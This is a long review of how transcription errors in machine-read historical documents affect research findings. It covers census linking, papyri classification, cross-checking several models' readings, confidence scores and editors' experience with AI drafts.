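If a quarter of the links are false, a true slope of 0.4 appears as 0.3. The errors can also create a false trend. If 40% of links are false in early censuses and 20% in later ones, a constant slope of 0.4 appears to rise from 0.24 to 0.32, as if opportunity had declined.

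Mattheis (2024), in *Spurious Mobility in Imperfectly Linked Historical Data*, contrasts false links with random error. If a transcriber reads sons' incomes sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by amounts unrelated to anything else, the estimated slope of son's income on father's income becomes less precise but stays correct on average. The same random errors in fathers' incomes flatten the slope. False links flatten it whether the wrong record is the son's or the father's.

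Mattheis argues that false links have misled historians about mobility in the United States. Earlier work found exceptionally high mobility among White men born before the Civil War. The usual calculation gives a slope of around 0.15 for these men, where a higher slope means less mobility. After correcting for false links, Mattheis gets about 0.3, similar to the present. For men born around 1900, the corrected slope is nearly 0.5, which is higher than in any part of the country today.

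The correction uses each man's occupation from two later links and assumes that the errors in the two are independent. If both links lead to the same wrong man, his occupations will probably agree, and the method will tend to treat the false link as a true one. Mattheis tested the correction by adding errors to copies of the 1940 census, where the true links were known, and the method removed 50% to 90% of the bias.

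In contrast, Hwang and Squires found that correcting names and ages had a negligible effect on estimates of mobility. The two results may be compatible, because Mattheis tries to remove the effect of all false links, whatever caused them. Even with correct names, a program can confuse two men who share a name, birth state and age, so many false links probably remained in Hwang and Squires' data. Bailey and colleagues' results also suggest that false links are the main problem. Trained reviewers rejected 15% to 37% of the links that widely used programs made, and such errors weakened the estimated tie between fathers' and sons' incomes by up to 20%. Once Bailey and colleagues removed the false links, the programs no longer gave statistically different estimates. Historians of mobility therefore lose many links to transcription errors, but the evidence that these errors distort the main finding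 is weak.

### Measuring the bias with a random sample

Findings can be biased even when accuracy is high. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel, 2026) shows this with the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. A program that guessed each person's gender from their name was right 81% of the time, but it misclassified a third of the women as men and few of the men as women. Those women's lower incomes pulled down the average for "men", so women appeared to earn about 49% of what men earned instead of the true 44%. The program wasn't reading handwriting, but a transcription error that was more common for one gender could have the same effect.

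Johansen and colleagues then used the true gender of 326 randomly chosen people to estimate the program's bias and correct for it. The corrected figure was 44%. It was more precise than an estimate from the 326 people alone because it also used the program's guesses for everyone else.

The calculation is simplest for an average. If a machine has read *N* payments and a historian has checked *n* of them at random, the corrected average is

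$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} m_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (m_i - h_i)$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the machine's reading of a payment and *h<sub>i</sub>* the historian's. If the machine's unchecked readings average 20 pounds, and its checked ones are 1.5 pounds too high on average, the corrected figure is 18.5 pounds.

Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *The Measurement Revolution?* that such corrections work however biased the machine's errors are, because historians can estimate the bias from the checked sample. But the sample has to be random. A historian who checks only the pages that look doubtful will get the wrong correction unless the calculation accounts for how the pages were chosen. The correction also doesn't remove mistakes that the historian and the machine share.

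### Adding errors to Greek papyri

The census studies concern a single use of transcriptions. Repushko and Chepel tested four uses and controlled the error rate themselves. They took the published texts of 63,846 Greek papyri, reduced them to the letters on the papyrus, and then substituted, inserted and deleted letters at random until the CER reached a chosen level between 1% and 50%. For each level, they tested how well small programs could do four jobs that a papyrologist might want done with an unpublished text:

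- tell documents, such as receipts and contracts, from literature
- sort documents into four types
- search for a word, name or phrase
- estimate the date

The programs that classified and dated the texts had been trained on error-free text. Repushko and Chepel looked for the highest character error rate (CER) at which the programs for each task kept 90% of their score on error-free text. They also ran the best program for each task on real output from their recogniser, Anagnostes.

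| Task | Highest CER that keeps 90% of the score | Score kept on real output, CER 10–20% | Score kept on real output, CER 20–50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary or documentary | 20% | 98% | 94% |
| Type of document | 7.5% | 99% | 93% |
| Search with ranked results | 5% | 84% | 62% |
| Dating | 3% | 83% | 51% |

The tasks tolerate different amounts of error because they rely on different amounts of the text. Literature and documents use different words throughout, so a program can miss many of them and still tell the two apart, but a search depends on one particular string. Queries of three to six letters tolerated a CER of only 3%, while queries of 10 to 12 letters tolerated 20%, since a long query is still recognisable with a letter or two wrong.

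Errors also affect what a historian can conclude from a search. At a CER of 20%, 84% of the texts that an exact search found did contain the query, but the search missed many others that contained it. A hit is therefore fairly good evidence that the phrase is there, but a historian who finds nothing has little reason to conclude that it is absent.

Even with a perfect transcription, the best dating program was wrong by 55 years on average and put a third of the papyri in the wrong century. At the 90% threshold, where it keeps 90% of its score on perfect text, its average error would be about 61 years. Improving the dating method, for example by using the shapes of the letters as well as the words, would help more here than improving the transcription.

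Some papyri carry an exact date, but many of the "correct" dates are editors' judgements based on handwriting and contents, usually to within a century. The programs learned from the midpoints of these ranges, and Repushko and Chepel also scored them against the midpoints. A program that dates papyri as the editors do will therefore score well even where the editors are wrong. The 3% threshold marks where transcription errors start to reduce agreement with the editors, and accuracy about the true dates may start to fall at a different point.

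The length of the text often mattered more than the error rate. On fragments of fewer than 20 letters, the programs could barely tell literature from documents even with a perfect transcription. Missing lines did less harm to dating and classification than misread lines did. Removing 30% of the lines from an otherwise perfect text affected both tasks about as much as a CER of 5% to 10%. Missing lines did more harm to searching, because a search can't find a phrase in a line that the software skipped.

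The program that did best on perfect text sometimes did worse than others on text with errors. When programs sorted texts by type, the most accurate one on perfect text scored 0.91 out of 1, but only 0.16 at a CER of 30%. Another scored 0.81 on perfect text and 0.47 at a CER of 30%. The ranking of linking methods in the census study also changed when the text had errors, so historians should test programs on transcriptions with realistic errors before choosing one.

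### Why real errors did less harm

To compare real and artificial errors, Repushko and Chepel ran Anagnostes on 373 papyri that were not in its training data. For each papyrus they made five artificial versions with exactly as many errors as the real output. The papyrus and the number of errors were the same, so any difference in the results had to come from the kind or position of the errors.

Artificial errors harmed performance much more than real transcription errors did. In identifying document type, the best program scored 0.86 on the correct text, 0.82 on the real machine transcriptions and 0.50 on the text with artificial errors. In dating documents, real errors added 27 years to the best program's average error, while artificial errors added 62 years.

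Repushko and Chepel think the reason is that real errors come in clusters. A recogniser fails on a damaged or badly written word and then reads the next one correctly, whereas their artificial errors were never adjacent. The programs work mostly with short sequences of letters, and clustered errors leave more of these intact. For example, a line of 20 letters with errors at letters 4, 8, 12 and 16 contains only one sequence of four correct letters, while a line with errors at letters 9 to 12 contains ten.

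The real output fits this explanation. Three-quarters of its errors were next to another error, and 60% of the four-letter sequences survived, compared with 37% in the artificial versions. Artificial errors also did less harm when Repushko and Chepel grouped them into short runs. But clustered errors can still do harm for some purposes. If they all fall on one surname, a historian can't tell who paid a tax, even though the program can still identify the receipt.

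The thresholds are therefore probably too strict for real transcriptions, but the evidence is limited. Only 44 of the 373 papyri had a CER below 10%, the range containing the thresholds for dating, search and document type. The comparison also left out lines that Anagnostes had missed or read too badly to match with the edition, typically 11% of a papyrus. All the real errors came from one recogniser. A vision-language model that replaces a hard word with a plausible one may also produce clusters of errors, but its false words could distort search results or estimated dates in ways this experiment did not test.

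### No single pass mark

Repushko and Chepel note that some earlier work calls a transcription good if more than 98% of its characters are correct and poor if fewer than 90% are. These labels don't reliably show what a historian can do with a transcription. One with a character error rate of 20% counts as poor but is good enough for separating literary papyri from documents. The two transcriptions of the 1940 census may have differed on little more than 2% of the letters in people's names, and that was enough to lose many links.

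How low the CER must be depends on the use, and a low overall CER is not enough when the errors fall more heavily on one group. A historian comparing labourers with clerks needs to know the CER for each group, even if the overall rate is 1%.

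## Finding errors by comparing several machine readings

An archive that runs a transcription model on 100,000 new pages has no reference transcription for them, so it can't calculate a CER or tell which words are wrong. But it can run a second model on the same pages. If both models follow the same transcription rules, at least one of them is wrong wherever their texts differ, and a person can check the image at those places instead of proofreading every line. This won't find a shared error, which is a mistake that all the models make identically.

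### Three models on fifty English documents

Humphries tested the method in mid-2026 on the 50 English documents, for which he already had a reference, and reported the results in Generative History. Gemini 3 Pro's transcription had 139 wrong words out of 10,060, ignoring capitals and punctuation. To check it, he compared it with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and flagged every place where either differed.

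This produced 374 flags, covering just under 4% of the text. Of these, 106 (28%) marked real errors, which made up 76% of all the errors in the text. A proofreader checking only the flags would find an error in every three or four, compared with one in every 72 words when reading the whole text.

Correcting the 106 errors lowered the modified WER from 1.33% to 0.33%. The strict WER fell only from 4.42% to 3.53%, because most of the errors it counts are in capitalization and punctuation, which Humphries left out of the check.

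Humphries used to give a second model the images and the first model's transcription and ask it for corrections. That worked well with older models, but the newest ones introduce about as many errors as they fix, so he now has a person decide what to correct.

In replies to readers of Generative History, he also gave results for other combinations of checkers:

| Gemini 3 Pro checked against | Words flagged | Errors found, out of 139 | Flags that were errors |
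|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 211 | 74 (53%) | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 280 | 89 (64%) | 32% |
| Both | 374 | 106 (76%) | 28% |
| Both, and GPT-5.5 | about 800 | 121 (87%) | about 15% |

GPT-5.5 found 15 more errors but more than doubled the number of words to check. Finding each of those 15 meant checking about 28 extra words, compared with 3.5 words for each of the first 106. Humphries thinks the extra checking isn't worthwhile for such minor errors, though an editor preparing a scholarly edition might disagree.

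The flags marked 76% of the errors, but a reviewer still has to choose the right reading each time. With five false alarms for every two errors, the reviewer will probably leave some of the flagged errors uncorrected. Humphries also has an interest in the result, since he develops ArchivePearl, an online transcription tool that uses this method and charges users enough to cover its costs.

A study of Manchu, the language of China's Qing dynasty, gives a similar result without that interest. *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) tested three systems on 753 images of single words from five handwritten and two printed sources. Two vision-language models made 28 and 32 errors, and a specialised recogniser made 34. The three systems' readings differed for 67 words (9%), which included 22 of the best system's 28 errors (79%). For the other six errors, all three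 systems gave the same wrong reading.

The researchers took the systems' majority reading instead of asking a person, which reduced the errors from 28 to 13. Settling disagreements with an eighteenth-century Manchu dictionary did no better, partly because the dictionary lacked many inflected forms. A person who judged all 67 disagreements correctly would leave only the six errors that all the systems shared.

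### What the comparison missed

All three of Humphries's models made the same error in the remaining 33 cases. About a third were modernised or corrected spellings, such as "Moose" for the writer's "Mooss". Another third involved page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the difference was often in how to mark the damage (*pow[er]*, *pow* or a note that the word is illegible). The rest included three misread dates or numbers, two insertions and five deletions.

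Humphries concludes that none of the errors would change the meaning of a text. The three misread dates or numbers seem to contradict this, because such errors are among the most likely to mislead a historian. Three in 10,000 words is a low rate for letters and minutes, but an account book contains many more numbers, so more could be misread.

The count of 33 shared errors is also a minimum, because Humphries could count an error only where the reference differed from the models. If the person who made the reference also typed "Moose", the error would not appear in any of Humphries's figures.

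Models can even agree on text that isn't on the page. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) describes a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal, which the model OvisOCR2 transcribed as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" repeated 1,490 times. Three other models write the same sentence once on a blank page and then stop, so a comparison of those three would show perfect agreement.

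The 1,490 repetitions are easier to catch, even without a second model. Of 26 models tested on 2,165 pages, 19 got stuck in a loop at least once, and the worst did so on more than 6% of pages. Van Strien suggests looking for outputs that reach the length limit or, if the limit is unknown, for several outputs in a batch that share the same maximum length. These two checks show only that the text was probably cut off, because a long page that the model was reading correctly can also reach the limit. Another check is to compress the end of the text with an ordinary file compression program, because repeated text compresses to a very small size. The last 500 bytes of the OvisOCR2 output shrank to 12% of their size.

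### How alike different models' mistakes are

Some researchers have assumed that shared errors are rare. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, propose a score based on the idea that correct readings of an image resemble one another while wrong ones differ. They tested it on 1,000 pages of modern documents whose transcriptions people had graded for accuracy. A second model checked each page either by transcribing it, so that the two texts could be compared, or by judging the first transcription against the image. With a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the checker, comparison had an F1 score of 51 out of 100, and judging had a score of 36. When the transcriptions were nearly perfect, however, judging did better with two of the three checkers, and the best transcriptions of English handwriting are now close to that standard.

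Humphries's figures show that the models' errors are far from independent. Flash had a modified WER of 2.58%, so if its errors were unrelated to Gemini 3 Pro's, it should have misread about four of the 139 words that Pro misread. Instead, it gave the same wrong reading as Pro for 65 of them. Models share errors because the same bad handwriting is hard for all of them, and because they are trained on similar text, which biases them toward the same words.

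Research in other fields has also found that language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors are more alike when both are accurate, and when they share a developer or base design. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

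Some of that agreement is coincidence, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers. Shared errors should be rarer in transcription, where a word can be misread in many more ways. But when all three Manchu systems misread a word, they gave the same wrong reading in six cases out of seven.

Humphries compared models from different companies because he reasoned that they would make different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 found more of Gemini's errors than Gemini 3.5 Flash did, even though Flash transcribed more accurately by his modified score. But Opus also flagged about a third more words, which could explain much of the difference.

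*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested the precaution on true-or-false claims. The share of items that two readers both get wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, with 0 meaning that the errors are unrelated. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. Using one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose slightly. The researchers conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

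Model families may matter more in transcription than in that study, where the models were wrong so often that about half of their shared errors would have occurred by chance. Suppose two transcribers misread 1.4% and 2.6% of 10,000 words. By chance, they would both misread only about four words. The formula gives 71 shared errors with a correlation of 0.36 and 52 with a correlation of 0.26. Almost all of these errors come from the correlation, so lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a quarter of them.

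A different kind of software might reduce the overlap further. Gardella and colleagues compared how three vision-language models and DocTR, an older kind of recogniser, transcribed four misspelled words in the Uruguayan documents. The vision-language models corrected some of the misspellings, while DocTR seemed to copy the letters it saw, so it might expose modernised spellings that several vision-language models agree on. But DocTR had a median WER of 25% on these documents, compared with 5% for the best model, so it would flag roughly a quarter of all words. Showing only small differences wouldn't help much, because most misreadings, like most modernised spellings, differ by only a letter or two. In the Manchu test, 32 of the specialised recogniser's 34 errors involved a single character. That recogniser had trained on suitable material and was nearly as accurate as the two larger models,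 so a recogniser trained on the right kind of handwriting is a more practical checker than DocTR.

For some languages there may be no good second model. A reader of Generative History who works with Polish handwriting found that no other model came close to Gemini, so the only option left was to compare one Gemini model with another.

### Estimating how many errors nobody found

If two checkers work independently, the overlap between their findings can show how many errors both missed. Suppose that one finds 40 errors in a text and the other finds 30, and that 20 errors are on both lists. The second checker found 20 of the first one's 40 errors, or half. If it finds half of all errors, its 30 must be half of the total, so the text has 60. The two lists contain 50 different errors, which leaves 10 that nobody found. In general, the estimated total is

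$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers that each checker found and *m* is the number that both found. Ecologists count fish in the same way. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and see what proportion of a second catch carries a mark.

Errors that all the models share make the estimate too low. Suppose the text has another 20 errors that neither checker can detect because every model modernises the same spellings. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 80 and 30 errors remain unfound.

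Humphries's test provides real errors on which to check the formula. Flash exposed 74, Opus exposed 89, and together they exposed 106, so 57 errors were exposed by both. The formula gives 74 × 89 / 57, or about 116 errors, but the true number was 139. An archive relying on the estimate would think it had found over 90% of the errors and had about 10 left, when it had found 76% and had 33 left.

Most departures from independence probably make the estimate too low, since both checkers will tend to expose obvious misreadings and miss modernised spellings. The estimate can also be too high if one checker mainly exposes wrong names and the other mainly exposes wrong spellings, because their lists will overlap less than those of independent checkers.

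A safer way to count the remaining errors is to proofread a random sample of the words that no model flagged. Humphries's text had 33 errors in about 9,700 unflagged words, so someone who carefully checked 3,000 of them would expect to find about 10. This takes far longer than checking flags, but the estimate doesn't depend on how the models' errors are related. The proofreader can still miss errors, because someone who has read "Moose" in the transcription may also see it on the page.

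### Asking one model five times

A single model can also provide several readings. At each step, a vision-language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The user can set the software to always take the most probable piece, which normally gives the same transcription each time, or to pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the model assigns similar probabilities to two letters, random picking will produce one letter in some runs and the other in the rest.

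Mattingly (2026), in *Where the Readings Disagree*, describes a program that uses this to mark doubtful words:

1. The model reads the page five times with random picking turned on.
2. The program compares the five transcriptions and keeps the one that is closest overall to the others.
3. It lines up the other four with that one, character by character.
4. Each word's score is the share of runs that wrote exactly that word in that place. The program flags words that score below 50%.

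The model is small enough to run on a laptop. It was trained on about 33,000 medieval pages to produce diplomatic transcriptions, and its CER on unseen pages is about 12%. Mattingly first tested it on a page from a late tenth-century Gospel book in Caroline minuscule, a clear, rounded script well covered in its training. The five runs agreed completely on 71 of the 96 words, and the average score was 89%. The program flagged 11 words. In one line, the abbreviation *Dñe* ("Lord") scored 20%, meaning no other run transcribed it exactly the same way. Mattingly also tried two pages in Old English, a language absent from the model's training.

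Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement between models, because the runs share everything the model has learned. If a model gives the wrong reading "Moose" a probability of 99%, all five runs will produce it 95% of the time, and the word will look certain. At 70%, all five will produce it only 17% of the time. The method therefore finds errors where the model gave other readings a substantial probability. Mattingly says that most of this model's errors concern conventions, such as where to divide words or which form of a letter to type, and a model that strongly favors the wrong convention will repeat the error in every run.

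Random picking can also add errors. In Karamolegkou and colleagues' tests on printed Greek, it raised the mean CER of one model, DeepSeek-OCR, from 7.8% to 12.9%, mostly because of a few very bad pages. An archive could keep the ordinary transcription as its text and use the random runs only to mark doubtful words.

The probabilities behind these choices can serve as a check by themselves, if the software reveals them. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) tested this with a recogniser for Old Nepali manuscripts. It flagged each piece of text for which the model's second choice was at least 3.4% as probable as its first, the threshold that worked best. The flags caught only 26% of the wrong pieces, and 36% of the flags were correct. Humphries's comparison had a similar proportion of correct flags but caught almost three times the share of errors. The two results are only roughly comparable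 because the languages, models and units differ. The Nepali flags could also help correct errors, because the right answer was among the model's top three choices for more than half of the errors they caught.

These results fit earlier studies, cited in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), which found that confidence scores for words don't consistently track error rates and that modern models are overconfident. If a model's confidence is well calibrated, 90% of the words it gives a probability of 90% are correct. An archive can check this only against a reference transcription, so it has to transcribe some pages before it can rely on the scores for the rest. Bubula, Baierer and colleagues (2025), in *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, combine reference transcriptions and confidence scores in this way at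 the Berlin State Library.

### Scoring a text by how plausible it looks

Before several good models were available, researchers tried to judge a transcription from its language alone. In *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material*, Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues (2022) wanted to choose the best of several recognisers for the untranscribed letters of the Bullinger correspondence. They measured what share of the words and short letter sequences appeared in a large collection of Latin, and how well a language model predicted the text. They concluded that a language model which predicts hidden words from their neighbours could compete with word lists, so nobody had to compile a list for each language.

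Simple checks against a word list are unreliable for medieval texts. *Ground-truth Free Evaluation of HTR* (Clérice, 2022) gives the example of the Old French word *cheval* ("horse"), which has 36 recorded forms in one collection of texts. A word list with only the usual form would mark a correct transcription of any other form as an error, while a list with all 36 would accept a misreading that turned one form into another. Scribes also abbreviated words under several systems, so the list would need every abbreviated form too.

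Clérice trained a classifier to recognise bad transcriptions instead. To get realistic errors, he stopped the training of several recognisers early and ran them on manuscripts that already had transcriptions. This gave him about 323,000 lines with known error rates. He used them to train the classifier to sort lines into four groups: a CER below 10%, 10% to 25%, 25% to 50%, and 50% or more. It did much better than a method based on short letter sequences and was most reliable for the best and worst groups. Clérice then used it on a sample of 1,800 manuscripts from the French national library. A library can use a classifier like this to find manuscripts its software can't read, but not to distinguish a transcription with a CER of 1% from one with 9%, because both fall in the same group.

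Language scores can catch nonsense, but they are a poor check on a vision-language model. If the manuscript has "Mooss", the wrong transcription "Moose" gets the better score because it is a more common word. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers*, argues that fluent but invented text will score well under any such method, because the score does not depend on what is on the page.

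### Manuscripts that also exist as typescripts

Beskorovainyi's alternative uses a second copy of the text. The papers of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, fill 51,008 scanned images, and few of the texts have a published edition to compare with. But many of the manuscripts have a typed copy in the same file, and software reads typing much more accurately than handwriting. Beskorovainyi therefore had models transcribe both versions and used the share of matching words to estimate how accurately the models had read the handwriting.

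The median agreement across 1,759 pairs of pages was 37% of words. Two files also had a published edition to check this estimate against. In 55 pairs from these files, the two readings agreed on a median of 35% of words, and the reading of the handwriting matched the edition on 34%. The method can also help an archive choose between models. In a comparison of two models on 48 handwritten sheets, the more expensive model was closer to the typed copy on 37 sheets and the cheaper one on 11.

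The estimate might be less exact elsewhere. The program paired pages by the similarity of their transcriptions and dropped pairs that differed too much, so the worst-read pages may be missing. A spelling that the software modernised in both copies would count as a match. The method also needs the typed reading to be much more accurate than the handwritten one. In the two files with editions, the typed reading matched the edition on a median of 87% of words. If a model read the handwriting with 98% accuracy, most of the differences would come from the typed side, and the estimate would be far too low.

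The estimate showed that handwriting this difficult ruled out one planned use of the transcriptions. Beskorovainyi wanted to see what had changed between Tsiolkovsky's two drafts of *The Cosmic Ship*. His first comparison produced a convincing table of 89 differences, but the program had matched four words of one draft with 1,877 of the other and labelled the result a rewritten passage. The transcriptions of the two drafts shared 19% of their words, while two readings of the same page in one of those files shared a median of 32%, so misreading alone could account for all the differences. He has since changed the program to report no differences when two texts are less alike than two readings of one page.

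## What archives and editors report from using machine transcripts

Archives and editors who work with machine transcripts find failures that the CER doesn't reveal. Their reports are good evidence that a failure happens, because one clear example proves it, but weak evidence of how common it is, since few projects count their errors. The reports also can't show whether the software made the final text better or worse, because projects seldom transcribe the same pages without it.

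### Deaths missing from the prison registers

A team with one researcher in Havana and three in Glasgow is using an AI model to transcribe twelve volumes of logbooks from Havana's royal prison. Clerks there recorded each prisoner's name, age, legal condition, alleged offence and eventual fate. The Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana’s Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)* describes entries for thousands of men, women and children, both free and enslaved. Sanjurjo (2026) reports in *The Machine’s Silences* that the model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but typically errs by leaving things out. It has omitted marginal notes, second offences and the short line recording that a prisoner died.

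Sanjurjo gives no counts. But omissions are harder to notice than invented words, so if the team still found more omissions, they were probably more common.

A low CER would not rule out this kind of failure. Suppose a register has 1,000 entries of 300 characters each, and 40 of the entries include a 25-character note of a death. If a transcript omits those notes but is otherwise perfect, its CER is only 0.33%, yet a historian using it would conclude that nobody died in the prison.

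Proofreading can miss omissions because of the direction in which people check. A proofreader who takes each phrase of the transcript and looks for it on the page will find an invented phrase, because it isn't there. But nothing in the transcript prompts the proofreader to look for a line that the model skipped, and the text on either side may read smoothly. Several procedures would catch more omissions:

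- Count the entries and marginal notes on the image before opening the transcript, then compare the totals.
- Read from the image to the transcript, finding each written line in the typed text.
- Have software detect the lines of writing on the page and flag any with no matching text.
- Look for entries that lack something every entry should have. A prisoner with no recorded fate is suspicious, but this check won't reveal a missing second offence, because most prisoners may not have had one.

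The Havana team gets two readings of each page, each made without reference to the other. Comparing them reveals an omission if only one reading leaves the text out, but may reveal very little if both come from models that tend to skip marginal notes.

Participants who spent a week at Besançon correcting transcriptions of medieval Bibles also found missing text. According to the Paris Bible Project's *PBP Correct-a-thon Besançon 2023 #4* (2023), a specialised recogniser trained on similar manuscripts read difficult abbreviations correctly but missed whole lines that were easy to read. The participants suspected that their phone photographs were the cause. If they were right, difficult handwriting is a poor guide to where lines will be missing.

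### What the editors of presidential letters still check

The Taylor-Fillmore project publishes letters of US presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore. In American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026), the project's director describes trying Gemini 3 Pro on some of them. The model read nearly every word of a hastily written page by the party boss Thurlow Weed, whose handwriting the director calls horrendous. In another letter, it changed "Vetos" to "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills.

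Most of the other problems concerned details that a scholarly edition has to preserve. Gemini often got punctuation and capitals wrong, recognised raised letters only occasionally, and did not reproduce underlining. It rarely marked a word as uncertain. Where a writer had covered one word with another, the edition prints both. Gemini could not read the hidden word, and the correction also made it misread the word written over it. The director did not measure error rates, so the tests show which errors editors need to look for but not how common they are.

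Currently, a student or editor on the project types each letter and proofreads it against the original. An editor who did not type it proofreads it again, and then the other editor does. The director then settles any remaining doubts, and one of the editors sometimes travels to the archive to look at the paper itself. The director would let Gemini produce the first draft but keep all the proofreading, and therefore doesn't expect the edition to appear any sooner.

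*Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) gives some support for that expectation. It compared how long editors took to edit speeches transcribed by people and by software. The software's transcripts took about 15% longer per word. Even perfect automatic transcripts would save only about 4% of the time, by the study's calculation, because editors spent most of their time reading the text rather than correcting errors. Speech software has improved a great deal since then, but editors still need as long to read the text.

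Other editors find drafts more useful for some documents than for others. Michelle Kukan, a history student who tested two AI tools for the Jane Addams Papers, concluded in 2025 that they were not yet good enough for the edition but helped with long typed documents. FromThePage's *The AI Encyclical and the Question of Efficiency* (2026) quotes Laura Morreale, who compared her own transcription of a handsome Crusader-era manuscript with Gemini's. About half of the differences were reasonable editorial choices, such as whether to expand the abbreviation for Jerusalem. She felt she lost something by not working through the text herself, and hoped AI would take on "very ugly (and tedious)" financial records instead.

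FromThePage, a website where volunteers transcribe documents for archives, reports in *How Good HTR is Changing What & How We’re Transcribing* (2026) that volunteers who avoided account books are now willing to correct them once Gemini has typed the columns. Gemini can also get the layout wrong. It turned a two-column Middle English poem into a table that looked acceptable but made no sense when read. FromThePage offers these drafts to its customers, so it has an interest in their success, but it reports the failures too.

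### Good enough to search, good enough to cite

Historians can search with a transcript that leads them to the right page, but to cite it they must be able to quote it without looking at the page. These two standards can be far apart, as with the Archive of the Crown of Aragon, whose medieval registers can run to 300 leaves of dense Gothic script. Spain's government has put images of many of these registers online without transcriptions.

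The University of New Mexico's *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* (2026) describes how a historian there transcribes whole registers. An AI agent, Claude Code, downloads the images and sends each one to Gemini and Claude. It then merges the two transcriptions and collects the results in a single file. A 300-page register takes about 12 hours and costs about $75, or 25 cents a page. The historian found the results good enough for searching but not for citation, and dates were still unreliable after several improvements.

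Merging the models' transcripts leaves one reading for each word, so a historian who keeps only the merged file loses the disagreements between the models, which would have shown where to check. Because the dates are unreliable, someone looking for all the letters from one year may miss many, although a search for a town's name will find the letters about it.

A historian who quotes a few letters can search an imperfect transcript and then, with little extra work, check the quoted passages against the images before citing them. This is a good argument for publishing imperfect transcripts with the images beside them. In *Learnings from Building a Machine That Reads Luhmann's Handwriting Good Enough*, Aslander makes the case for the card index of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. About 47,000 of its 73,715 cards had no transcription, and the existing manual transcriptions contained errors. He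 argues that researchers are better off with a searchable text that has confidence scores than with nothing.

CER thresholds don't separate the two standards well. FromThePage's *How Do You Know Whether AI Is "Good Enough"?* (2025) repeats three levels proposed by Humphries. At a CER of 3%, a text is an untrustworthy first draft. At 1% it needs close proofreading, and at 0.5% it is trustworthy, with one or two wrong characters per page. That error count is too low for most documents, because 0.5% of a 2,000-character page is ten characters. A model's level also depends on the scoring rule. On the English documents, Gemini 3 Pro falls between the first two levels by strict CER and between the second and third by modified CER.

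### Checking a large database

Historians who compile figures from machine transcripts can't check every passage, because each figure draws on thousands of pages. In the database made from the English port books, coal appears in more than 101,000 cargo entries, more than any other commodity. Scattered misreadings are unlikely to change that ranking. The University of Southampton also reports that the records for 1696–97 alone list over 500,000 imported animal skins. If the software read one shipment of 500 skins as 50,000, the error would account for about a tenth of that total. The university's announcement gives no error rate or description of how the team checked the data. Measuring the error rate in a random sample of entries, and checking the largest quantities separately, would show how far to trust each figure.

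The Missouri State Archives has published more about its methods, though its transcribers are volunteers. Brumfield and Dougan (2022), in *Mistakes We Make*, describe how it indexes death certificates:

1. Two volunteers type the same certificate into a form, without seeing each other's work.
2. If every field matches, the archive accepts the result.
3. If not, a third volunteer types the certificate. The archive accepts that version if it matches either of the first two.
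4. If it matches neither, a member of staff decides.

About 65% of certificates pass at the second step, and about 15% reach the staff. Brumfield estimates that if only one person typed each certificate, about one in six would contain an error. The true figure may be higher, because two volunteers can make the same mistake. The 1970 form had 21 fields, so if disagreements in different fields were unrelated, a 65% match over the whole form means the volunteers disagreed on about 2% of individual fields.

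Double typing takes two volunteers per page, so Brumfield suggests using it only for the most important fields, such as the dead person's surname. An archive with good software could also use the machine's reading as one of the two versions and need only one volunteer per page. But the comparison will reveal fewer errors if the volunteer sees the machine's version before typing.

### Does correcting a draft give a worse text?

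A machine transcript may influence the person who corrects it. For example, a proofreader who has read "Moose" in the transcript may then see that word in the manuscript. Psychologists call this influence of a first suggestion anchoring.

Participants at Besançon reported that the software "pushes us to use a particular abbreviation" and that they often had to ask whether its reading was really on the page. In their manuscript, for instance, the scribe's sign for *ue* at the end of a word often looked like a semicolon, but the recogniser always produced the form it had learned from other manuscripts. Their account can't show how often the software influenced them without their noticing.

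A direct test would give experienced readers the same manuscript pages, some with a machine draft and some without, and score both sets of results against a careful reference. No published experiment seems to have done this for historical handwriting with current models. The closest evidence comes from easier documents and other tasks.

*User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala* (Rijhwani, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of machine drafts on typewritten texts in Kwak'wala, an endangered language of the Pacific coast of North America. Nine people each transcribed the same nine pages. They typed three from scratch, corrected a draft for three, and corrected a better draft for the other three. The researchers varied which pages came with which draft, so that fast typists and hard pages would not distort the comparison. The drafts cut transcription time by more than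 half. Only one of the 81 transcripts differed by 1% or more from the most experienced participant's version.

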